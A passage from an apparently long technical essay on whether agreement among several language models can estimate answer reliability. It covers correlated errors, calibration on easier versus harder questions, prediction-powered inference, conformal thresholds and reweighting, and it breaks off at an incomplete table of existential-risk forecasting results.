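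The product in brackets is the probability that all *M* models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. If four models are each right 60% of the time and ρ is 0.5, then k = 1 and the product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.19, compared with 0.026 if the models were independent. If *s* is 0.5, the four models agree on a wrong answer on 1.2% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 97% of the time. If *s* is 0.9, they agree on a wrong answer on 12.5% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 75% of the time.

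The simple formula predicted unanimous errors on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the true figure was 14%. Liu then allowed for several tempting wrong answers instead of one, which brought the prediction to 15.5%. With that change, the model's predictions of the panel's overall accuracy were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the seven benchmarks.

These predictions are less impressive than they sound, because *a* and ρ came from the same labelled questions whose results the formula was predicting. Liu found that the pattern of wrong answers carried over from six benchmarks to the seventh, but still measured *a* and ρ on the seventh. Both would be unknown for questions that nobody can check.

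### Where the two studies conflict

The two studies tested different models but got fairly similar results on GPQA, the only benchmark that Ding's cross-company check covered in any depth. By Ding's counts, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus were right 73–79% of the time when they agreed, and Liu's four models were right on 77% of their unanimous answers, though both samples are tiny.

The gap between that 77% and GPT-4.1's 52% is also less striking than it looks, because the coverage is so different. GPT-4.1 reached 80% self-consistency on 77% of the GPQA entries, but Liu's panel was unanimous on only 13% of the questions. A fair comparison would compare the two risk–coverage curves at the same coverage and on the same version of the questions.

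The studies also use agreement for different purposes. Liu uses it as a *verifier*, to pick the best of twelve answers that Qwen3-235B has already written. On an AIME set of 30 problems, the panel picked a right answer 17 times, while the most common of Qwen's own answers was right 11 times. On GPQA the gain was only 2.6 points, which could be chance. Ding measured how well the level of agreement estimates the chance that the chosen answer is right, and a method can do this poorly even if it is good at picking answers.

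Liu and Ding disagree about whether agreement can serve as a confidence score without labels. Liu describes it as a free, calibrated signal for deciding when to abstain, while Ding warns against using it on its own. The MMLU-Pro results support Ding, since a user who trusted only unanimous answers would still have been wrong 30% of the time. Liu concedes much of the point in an appendix, acknowledging that predicting the panel's reliability in a new field takes a few hundred labelled questions from that field.

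Neither study shows that asking different models gives a better confidence score than asking one model repeatedly. Liu found the opposite on the AIME set. Different models chose the right answer more often, but one model's self-consistency was better at ranking its answers from most to least reliable. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found something similar for large models judging whether one variable directly causes another. Agreement between one model's answers to differently worded prompts ranked right answers above wrong ones 77% of the time, compared with 70% for agreement between models. For small models, agreement between models worked best.

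Both studies support using disagreement to decide which questions need more samples or more models. Ding found that stopping once a model's samples agreed would have cut the number of samples by 60% with no loss of accuracy. Liu matched the accuracy of the full four-model panel by asking two models first, and the other two only when the first two disagreed.

### A perfect record on nine papers

In the CausalVerify audit mentioned at the start, four language models labelled the research method used in each of 259 economics papers, and one human annotator labelled 30 of them. Strong consensus among the models had a perfect record, but on only nine papers.

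| Votes for the leading label | Papers | Human gave the same label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four of four | 9 | 9 (100%) | 66–100% |
| Two of four, the other two split | 16 | 9 (56%) | 33–77% |
| No single leading label | 5 | – | – |

The difference between the first two rows is probably real, since chance would put all seven mismatches in the second row only about one time in 42. But nine matches out of nine are compatible with a true rate as low as 66%. *CausalVerify* deliberately oversampled papers on which the models disagreed. This was sensible for finding bad labels, but it left few papers in the group that matters most for deciding whether to trust agreement.

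The audit also measures agreement with one person, who could make the same mistakes as the models or different ones. In the tutoring study described earlier, *Agreement Is Not Validity*, the majority label of the three models had a kappa of 0.57 with the human reference, slightly below the best single model's 0.60.

The lower end of the first row's interval would have reached 95% only if the annotator had matched the models on 72 papers in a row.

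## Fitting on easier questions and testing on harder ones

A curve fitted on resolved questions helps with uncheckable ones only if it still holds when the questions are different and probably harder. Researchers have tested this directly, first with image classifiers and more recently with language models. The early work was more ambitious because it tried to estimate accuracy on new data from agreement alone, without any labels for that data.

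### Two copies of one network

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same neural network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting point or the order of the images. They counted how often the two copies gave new images different labels. If each copy is wrong on a share ε of the images, the disagreement rate could range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never get the same image wrong. In practice it was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, networks with different starting points were wrong on 33.7% of the images and disagreed on 30.7%.

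This is a surprising coincidence. If two copies each get a share ε of yes/no questions wrong, and both are wrong on a share *w*, they disagree on 2(ε − *w*) of the questions. That equals ε only if *w* is ε/2, which means that when one copy is wrong, the other is also wrong exactly half the time.

Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration is enough to produce this balance. Take all the copies that the training procedure could produce, and treat the share of them that choose a label as that label's probability. Suppose these probabilities are calibrated on a set of data, so that whenever a share *q* of the copies choose a label, it is right with frequency *q*. The theorem says that the average disagreement between two copies then equals their average error on that set. (Calibration can hold for each label separately or, more weakly, for all labels pooled.)

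For example, suppose 80% of the copies label each picture in a group "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two random copies disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these pictures. If 80% of the pictures really show cats, a random copy is also wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. If only 60% show cats, two random copies still disagree on 32%, but a random copy is wrong on 44%.

The theorem therefore requires the raw agreement level to be a correct probability on the new data. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that this is circular, because checking calibration takes labels, and anyone who has them can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

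Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on more CIFAR-10 images and on a related set that includes pictures from another source. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and was worse overall on the related set. But the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, so disagreement remained a fairly good guide to error even where the theorem's guarantee was weak.

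Language models can violate the condition badly. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 repeated the same wrong answer so often that two of its samples would disagree far less often than they were wrong.

### Agreement on a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, don't assume calibration. They built on an earlier finding about many models tested on both familiar and shifted data, such as clear and foggy pictures. When researchers plot each model's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other, the points often fall on a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of models often falls on almost the same line, which suggests a procedure:

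1. On familiar, labelled data, measure each model's accuracy and each pair's agreement.
2. On the new data, measure each pair's agreement, which takes no labels.
3. Fit a line through the pairs, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is a transformation based on the normal curve that straightens the points.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use the same *a* and *b* to predict each model's new accuracy from its old accuracy.

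For a newer version of the ImageNet picture test, the agreement line had a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. This line predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old version will have 71% on the new one. The line through the actual accuracies gives 69%.

On eight shifts where the pairs lay on a line, a refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On images of cancer tissue and photos from wildlife cameras, the pairs did not lie on a line, and the errors were about 5 points. A user could have seen the poor fit without any labels and taken it as a warning.

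*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found the same pattern in question-answering models built from different base language models. However, the method estimates each model's accuracy, and the proposal needs the reliability of the answers on which models agree. On yes/no questions, one can be calculated from the other. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and agree on a share *A* of the questions, their shared answers are right with probability

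(A + a₁ + a₂ − 1) / (2A).

If two models are each right 70% of the time and agree on 70% of questions, their shared answers are right 79% of the time. If each model's true accuracy is only 60% and they agree just as often, their shared answers are right 64% of the time. Overestimating accuracy by 10 points would therefore make agreement look about 14 points more reliable than it is.

Nobody has a full explanation of why the two lines match. They did not match for simpler methods such as random forests, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal. If all the models shared a misconception about the new questions, their agreement would stay high and the line would probably overestimate their accuracy.

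### What happens to language models' confidence

Most tests with language models use labels only on the calibration set. Researchers typically choose a confidence threshold so that no more than, say, 10% of the answers above it are wrong, then apply that threshold to another dataset.

*SCOPE* (2026) fitted thresholds on one benchmark and tested them on another, using models that judge which of two responses is better. With a target error rate of 10%, thresholds from an easier benchmark led to error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds from harder benchmarks were too cautious on the easier one, with error rates of 3.5–6.7%. Thresholds did transfer between two benchmarks of similar difficulty.

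*Pause and Reflect* (2026), whose method combines several chains of reasoning into one answer, found a larger loss. For two of three small models, calibrating on an easier dataset and testing on a harder one raised the error rate to several times the target. The third model was about equally accurate on both datasets, and its error rate stayed close to the target whichever dataset was used for calibration. Both the difference in difficulty and a change in how the scores behaved on the new dataset contributed to the failures. In one case, the calibration set contained so many unanimous wrong answers that no threshold could meet a 5% target, so the method answered no questions.

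A model's stated confidence can exceed its accuracy even after training meant to calibrate it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained this way had an average confidence 23 points above its accuracy on a harder mathematics test and 52 points above it on a set of factual questions. On a reasoning test, preparing the model differently before this training cut the gap from 29 points to 8, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the model is prepared.

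Psychologists have long known of a similar "hard–easy effect" in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. As questions get harder, accuracy therefore drops more than confidence does, and overconfidence grows.

A correction learned on easy questions can still be better than none. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied them to a harder set, GSMHard. They consistently improved calibration there, while corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K. This fits the same explanation. A model that is overconfident on easy questions will usually be more overconfident on hard ones, so a correction that lowers its confidence helps even if it is too small.

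Differences other than difficulty between the fitting and test questions may harm calibration less. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* fitted a confidence score on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in others. The score's expected calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities.

Confidence scores can also remain useful for ranking answers after they have become too high or too low. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at equally difficult questions, across nine benchmarks and four models. The right attempt had the higher stated confidence about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user might therefore still be able to use miscalibrated scores to identify which answers to hard questions are more reliable, but not how reliable they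 are.

None of these tests measures agreement between different models, but Liu's published counts for a panel of four models allow a rough test of this. On MATH-500, 99.5% of the panel's unanimous answers were right. At that rate, about 358 of its 360 unanimous answers on the harder OlympiadBench would have been right, but only 333 (93%) were.

That loss is small compared with the drop in the panel's overall accuracy, from 96% to 73%. The models were unanimous on only 53% of the OlympiadBench questions, down from 85%, so most of the extra difficulty showed up as disagreement. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the same rate would make 478 of the 480 unanimous answers right, and only 337 were. An easy-to-hard test within one subject may therefore be weak evidence of how well the rate will hold in a different subject.

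### Ordering questions without knowing the answers

Benchmarks differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing whole benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. A cleaner test would sort the questions within one set by difficulty, though the choice of sorting method can determine the result.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a threshold fitted on easy questions to hard ones. In its first design, difficulty seems to have come from the tested model's own scores, so the hard questions were the ones on which it scored low. The threshold accepted no answers to them, which made it look safe. When a separate model's scores defined difficulty, the threshold accepted some answers, and the error rate for one Qwen model was 23%, well above the target.

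Sorting questions by how much the panel disagrees has the same flaw. The three solvers in the earlier example were unanimous on 80% of the questions. Their unanimous answers were right 97% of the time overall, but only 23% of the time on the hard tenth of questions. If we label the 20% of questions with the most disagreement as the hardest, that group contains no unanimous answers, so every error that all three solvers shared ends up among the "easy" questions.

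Difficulty estimates based on other models' results avoid some of this, but they need answer keys. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 mathematics questions, then estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. They also trained a program to judge from the text alone which of two questions is harder. Such a program could sort questions that nobody can answer by difficulty, but it learns from mistakes already identified with an answer key, so it has no obvious way to recognise a new kind of question that all the models get wrong.

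Li and colleagues describe their measure of difficulty as model-centric, and it can differ from what people find hard. Models did worse when the researchers changed only a question's wording or numbers, or added distracting information. The researchers assumed that people would find these versions as hard as the originals, but did not test this. Distracting information could mislead people too.

Human error rates measure a question's difficulty independently of the models. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collected 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. These rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in models' average accuracy when the models answered without extended reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The points examiners assigned to each question explained less (15%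 and 5%).

How hard a question is for people is only a partial guide to how hard it is for models. On the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, extended reasoning caused three models to miss between 4 and 11 questions each that they had got right without it. An 8-billion-parameter model solved nine of the 23 questions that students found hardest, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family solved six. The exam is also too easy for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two errors in 339 questions, which is far too few to measure how reliability changes with difficulty.

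Asking thousands of people to attempt every question is rarely possible. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to estimate questions' difficulty from the internal states of 60 models. Their estimates for questions from an American mathematics competition correlated at about 0.88 with human difficulty labels. Difficulty based on models' performance was harder to estimate, and those estimates got worse as one model improved with training. A similar method might estimate human difficulty for new questions, but success on competition problems doesn't show that it would work for questions about consciousness.

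Sometimes part of the question determines how hard it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* uses a test in which a model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and states its confidence that the guess is within a given number of years. Narrowing that range makes the task harder regardless of what a model knows. For forecasts, the time until the event is a rough equivalent, though distant events are not always harder to predict.

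### The held-out-hardest test

Anyone with a few hundred resolved questions could test transfer for a panel directly:

1. Choose an outside measure of difficulty, such as human error rates or expert ratings, before looking at the panel's answers.
2. Sort the questions by this measure and set aside the hardest 20%.
3. Fit a curve from agreement to reliability on the easiest 80%.
4. Use the curve to predict how many of the panel's answers to the hardest 20% are right at each agreement level.
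5. Compare these predictions with the actual counts.
6. Repeat with a random 20% set aside, to see how much of the error comes from difficulty rather than chance.

Suppose a panel of models answers 1,000 questions. On the easiest 800, it is unanimous 480 times and right on 456 of those, or 95%. If it is also unanimous on 60 of the hardest 200, a curve fitted to the easiest 800 predicts that 57 of those 60 answers will be right. If only 48 are right, reliability has fallen to 80%, with a 95% interval of 68–88%, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

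A poor measure of difficulty makes transfer look better than it is. The table shows the results the test would give for the three solvers in the earlier example, for whom a tenth of the questions are hard.

| How the questions are sorted | Unanimous answers right, easiest 80% | Unanimous answers right, hardest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| By the solvers' true difficulty | 99.99% | 81% |
| By a measure that puts half of the hard questions in the last fifth | 98% | 92% |
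| At random | 97% | 97% |
| By the solvers' own disagreement | 97% | no unanimous answers |

Human error rates probably fall between the first and third rows. A researcher who finds no loss should therefore check whether individual models did worse on the hardest fifth of the questions, because if they didn't, the test had little chance of detecting a problem.

A single split also gives only one measurement. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) criticises research on training models with easy examples because it often divides questions into only two groups, easy and hard. With enough questions, one could fit the curve on the easiest fifth and test it on each of the other four. If reliability falls steadily as questions get harder, one could add difficulty to the curve as a second input and use the hardest fifth to test whether that correction works.

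The test can also run over time. Researchers save the panel's answers to questions that nobody can check yet, fit the curve on questions that already have verified labels, and score the saved answers as their questions resolve. This is closer to the intended use, because the questions really are uncheckable when the panel answers them.

Researchers could get early results by testing open models whose training ended in 2024 on questions that scientists have settled since then. But the record of an old panel may not apply to a new one. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured how much more often models agreed on a reading task than a baseline would predict. This excess was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with human readers, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they share more errors, but the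 same level of agreement may mean something different for each generation.

The questions that resolve first may also be easier than those still open. To check, researchers could group the saved answers by how long each question took to resolve. If unanimous answers were right 90% of the time on questions that resolved within a year but only 75% on those that took three, users would have reason to expect accuracy below 75% on the questions still open.

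## Correcting consensus labels with a small verified sample

A few hundred verified labels can test a curve. If they are a random sample of a much larger set of claims, they can also correct the panel's consensus on the whole set, or determine a threshold for accepting answers with a guaranteed error rate.

### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a user wants to know what share of 10,000 claims are true, and 80% of them have a consensus label of "true". With so many claims, the standard error of that 80% is only 0.4 percentage points, but it doesn't measure how often the consensus is wrong.

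Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple correction. Let f be 1 if the consensus calls a claim true and 0 if it calls it false, and let Y be 1 if the claim really is true and 0 if it isn't. Since f = Y + (f − Y) for every claim,

share of claims that are true = average of f − average of (f − Y).

The first average requires no labels, so the user can compute it on all 10,000 claims. The second is the average error of the consensus, which the user estimates from a verified sample.

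Suppose experts check another 200 claims from the same source, picked at random. The consensus label is wrongly "true" for 24 of them (12%) and wrongly "false" for four (2%). The consensus therefore overstates the share of true claims by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%.

The error f − Y is +1 for 12% of claims, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The variance of the corrected estimate is

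0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 + 0.13 / 200 = 0.000666,

which gives a standard error of 0.026 and a 95% interval of 65% to 75%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for yes/no labels from a model and proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

The 200 verified labels alone would also give an estimate of about 70%, but with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. Reaching a standard error of 0.026 without the consensus would take about 315 verified labels, so using the consensus saves about 115 checks. Polling the panel on another million claims would barely reduce the standard error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 verified labels.

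The reduction in human labels varies a lot. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, and 5,569 instead of 6,653 in a study of income and health insurance.

The correction doesn't assume that the models err independently, so shared errors don't bias it, but they do make it less useful. Kohli estimated that nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single model matched or beat the whole panel in every condition. If a panel is right 72% of the time, as Kohli's was, and errs equally often in each direction on yes/no claims, a corrected estimate using 200 labels is only as precise as 150 labels would be on their own. The user would do better to ignore the panel and use the 200 labels alone.

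### Deciding how much weight the consensus gets

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem with a weight λ:

estimate = share true in the verified sample + λ × (share called true in the full set − share called true in the verified sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 uses the labels alone. With *n* verified claims and *N* unverified ones, the best value is

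λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

which the user estimates from the data. In the example, 68% of claims are true and called true, so the covariance is 0.68 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.12 and λ is 0.12 / (1.02 × 0.16) = 0.74. The estimate stays at 70%, because the consensus calls 80% of claims true in both sets, but it is now worth about 345 labels instead of 315. For the panel that is right 72% of the time, λ is 0.33 and the estimate is worth about 224 labels. That is a small gain, but better than a loss.

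With large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the labels alone. Very small samples are riskier because they can miss the errors entirely. In the example, a sample of 15 labels would contain no errors about one time in ten. The original correction would then leave the estimate at 80% with a standard error of 0.4 points, and the user would have no sign of a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces software that requires at least 15 labels before it reports statistics from a model judge. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges, the software's nine corrected tests kept their false-positive rates close to the intended level.

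The 200 labels also need to be ones that weren't used to choose the panel's members or weights. Otherwise, the consensus will look too accurate on them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) handles this by training on part of the labelled data and measuring errors on the rest, holding out each part in turn.

### Which claims to verify

Checking claims at random uses many labels on easy ones. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) check each claim with a probability π that is higher where they expect more errors. They divide each error they find by π, so an error on a claim with a 1-in-50 chance of being checked counts 50 times. The estimate remains unbiased, and in some of their experiments it needed over 80% fewer labels than an estimate from a random sample without predictions.

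The best π is proportional to the typical size of the error, which for yes/no claims is the square root of the error rate. Suppose the panel in the example is unanimous on 7,000 claims, with a 5% error rate, and split on 3,000, with a 35% error rate. The best plan checks about 94 unanimous claims and 106 split ones. This lowers the standard error to 0.024, from 0.027 under random checking. The figure for random checking is slightly higher than before because the number of checks now varies by chance.

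Agreement among the models helps show where errors are likely, but relying on it too much can make the estimate less precise. If the user assumes that unanimous answers are almost always right and checks only ten of them, each error found there counts as 700 errors and the standard error rises to 0.051, which is worse than using 200 random labels without the panel. About 60% of the time, the ten checks would find no errors, and the interval would be misleadingly narrow.

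Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with random checking. If the user in this example uses half of the 200 labels on claims picked at random, the standard error drops back to 0.024. So even a user who is confident in unanimity should use a good part of the labels to check unanimous answers.

*JuryProbe* (2026) also chooses which agreements to check. It looks for cases where several judge models are likely to accept the same corrupted factual claim, and sends those acceptances to be checked against evidence. This should catch errors, but the results can be used to correct an average only if each claim had a known, non-zero chance of being checked.

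### A better average doesn't identify the false claims

The correction applies to the average over all the claims, so it can't show whether any single claim is true. In the example, the consensus labels 8,000 claims true, but about 1,200 of them are false, and the corrected figure of 70% doesn't show which ones.

Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this difference. They asked seven open models whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions was correct. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. They then tried to estimate the share of correct answers from the judgments alone.

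Their method is a *latent class model*, a relative of the Dawid–Skene method. It treats the number of times a model says "correct" as coming from a mixture of two groups. If θ is the share of answers that are correct, ε₀ is the chance that the model accepts a wrong answer, and ε₁ is the chance that it rejects a correct one, the standard version gives the count *k* out of ten the distribution

k ~ θ × Binomial(10, 1 − ε₁) + (1 − θ) × Binomial(10, ε₀).

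This assumes that the ten judgments of an answer are independent once we know whether it is correct. But on the easier of two benchmarks, their correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones. When a model repeats its judgments, most counts are near 0 or 10, which the standard version treats as a sign of high accuracy. Its 95% intervals for ε₀ missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

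Zhang and Martinez added a single number for the correlation. The intervals then contained the right value in 19 of 21 cases on the easier benchmark and 12 of 21 on the harder one. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the models accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. A method without labels can't detect this from the counts, because swapping the correct and wrong answers fits them equally well. If 30% of the answers are correct, it could just as well report 70%, unless it assumes the judge is right more often than wrong.

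Verified labels remove this ambiguity. In the 35 cases where the assumption held, revealing whether 10% of the answers were correct cut the average error in the estimated share from 12 points to 3. The labelled answers had roughly the same mix of correct and incorrect as the full set, which makes this result look better than it otherwise would. But the labels didn't help identify which other answers were correct. The method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 81% of the time without labels and 75% with them.

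Zhang and Martinez also compared several methods on simulated data with 500 items, ten judgments per item and 50 random labels. The table shows the typical error in the estimated share, in percentage points. The "gap" is how much more often the model accepts correct items than wrong ones.

| Gap | Latent class, no labels | Latent class with labels | Prediction-powered inference | 50 labels alone |
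|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 8.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 20 points | 31.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| −30 points | 37.5 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 6.3 |

The latent class model has an advantage here because the simulated data follow its assumptions. Prediction-powered inference (without the tuned weight) beat the labels alone only when the judge was good. Both parts of the study concern repeated judgments from one model. Different models' errors are probably less correlated. But a panel could also be wrong more often than right on some kinds of claims, and its votes alone wouldn't show it.

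### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* helps with decisions about individual questions. It uses the calibration set to choose a threshold so that a set of accepted answers includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a panel, it could work as follows:

1. For each of *n* calibration questions, compute a score s = 1 − (share of the panel that gave the right answer).
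2. Sort the scores and take the *k*th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate the user will tolerate.
3. On a new question, accept every answer for which 1 − (share of the panel that gave it) is at or below the threshold.

With 199 calibration questions and α = 10%, *k* is 180. If the 180th score is 0.7, the user accepts every answer that at least three of ten models gave. The user therefore accepts one answer from a 9–1 split, two from a 7–3 split, and none if five answers get two votes each. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets a single answer as confidence, several as uncertainty, and an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify.

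The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration questions and the new question wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set includes the right answer whenever that rank is at most *k*, which has probability k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α. Tied scores can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the models are inaccurate or dependent on one another, although bad models produce larger sets.

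Sometimes no model on the panel gives the right answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to repeated samples from one model, notes that a limited number of samples complicates the method. A panel's limited number of answers does the same. On the MATH-500 questions that all 67 of Chen's models missed, no set built from their answers could include the right one.

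*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) describes two ways to apply the method to several models. One is to combine the models' scores and set a single threshold, as above. The other is to build a set of answers for each model and combine the sets, which needs more care. If five models' sets each miss the right answer 10% of the time, the set of answers common to all five could miss it up to 50% of the time.

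### Accepting one answer or none

A user who wants a single answer can adapt the method by giving each calibration question a score, which is the panel's agreement level if the consensus is wrong and 0 if it is right. The user takes the *k*th smallest score as the threshold and accepts a new consensus only if its agreement is higher. By the same argument about ranks, the chance that the user accepts a wrong answer is at most α. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) similarly filters the claims in a long answer, using a threshold chosen so that all the remaining claims are correct with a set probability.

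This guarantee limits wrong acceptances as a share of all questions, including those the user leaves unanswered. In the invented ten-model panel used earlier to illustrate calibration curves, a user who sets α = 10% accepts only the 60 unanimous answers, and nine of them are wrong. Those nine are 3% of the 300 calibration questions, well within the limit, but 15% of the accepted answers. A user who wants to limit the error rate among accepted answers needs a different guarantee.

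The guarantee is also only an average over easy and hard questions. If a user accepts every unanimous answer from the three solvers who find a tenth of the questions hard, 2.2% of all questions get a wrong accepted answer, which meets a 5% target. Among the hard questions, 21.6% do. A 90% guarantee could hold even if the panel failed on every hard question, as long as it was always right on the others.

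Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty would help, but it takes enough verified questions at each level and a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the panel. With α = 5%, a group of fewer than 19 calibration questions is too small to set a threshold, because *k* would be larger than the number of questions.

### Reweighting and its limit

These methods all assume that the verified questions resemble the target questions. When they don't, the guarantee can fail badly, as it did when *SCOPE* reused its thresholds on harder benchmarks.

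*Reweighting* can correct for some differences. If a kind of question makes up a larger share of the target set than of the calibration set, each calibration question of that kind gets more weight:

weight = share of the target set / share of the calibration set.

Suppose 10% of the questions in the three solvers' calibration set are hard, compared with 50% in the target set. Each hard calibration question then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each easy one gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. Weighting lowers the estimated share of unanimous answers that are right from 97% to 81%, which is the correct figure for the target set. It also makes the estimate less precise, because 200 calibration questions weighted this way give only about as much precision as 72 equally weighted ones.

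Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weights in prediction-powered inference and list three requirements. The user must know the ratio, every kind of target question must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set, and questions of the same kind must have the same distribution of answers in the calibration and target sets. In one test, they knew the ratio exactly because they had sampled the target population to overrepresent women, but people who use a panel will rarely know it exactly.

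*Weighted conformal prediction* applies the same weights to the calibration scores. It also gives the new question a weight, and if that weight is more than a share α of the total, the method has to accept every possible answer. Suppose one kind of question makes up half of the target set but only one of the 200 calibration questions. A new question of that kind has a third of the total weight, so at α = 10% the method accepts every answer. The warning is useful, but it depends on the user recognising that the question is of a rare kind.

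Questions that can never resolve can't appear in the calibration set. Reweighting divides by a question's probability of appearing there, which is zero for these questions, so it can't correct for their absence without a further assumption.

Suppose the 10,000 claims in the first example can never be checked, and the 200 verified claims come from a similar-looking set that can. The consensus labels 80% of the uncheckable claims true, but only 55% are, a bias of 25 points. Subtracting the 10-point bias measured on the verified claims gives 70%, which is still 15 points too high.

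The interval does not show the error. It still runs from 65% to 75% because it depends only on the votes and the 200 labels, neither of which has changed. Checking 2,000 resolvable claims instead of 200 would narrow it to about 68–72%, making the wrong answer look more certain.

A user could add an assumption about how the panel errs. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this when they counted plankton in images from 2014 using labels from 2013. They assumed that the share of plankton had changed but that the classifier's error rates for plankton and for other matter had not. In the example, the panel labels as true 97% of the checkable claims that are true and 40% of those that are false. If those rates also held for the uncheckable claims, 70% of those claims would be true. But with a bias of 25 points, the panel could be labeling 59% of the false uncheckable claims as true, and the resolved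 claims would not reveal it.

A more cautious user could assume only that the two biases differ by at most some number of points, and widen the interval by that number on each side. Allowing 5 points gives 60–80%, which still excludes the true figure of 55%. Including it would take an allowance of about 10 points, which the user would have to justify by arguing about how uncheckable claims differ from resolved ones.

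## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: questions that resolve and questions that do not

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in these subjects. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within a few years, while others were about risks over the rest of the century. Comparing the participants' answers to both kinds of question is one way to learn how uncheckable claims differ from resolved ones.

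The tournament rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

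### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

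Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A panel that always predicted no change would therefore have a good record, but that record would give little reason to trust it on a question about something unprecedented.

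Progress in AI was the largest surprise. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
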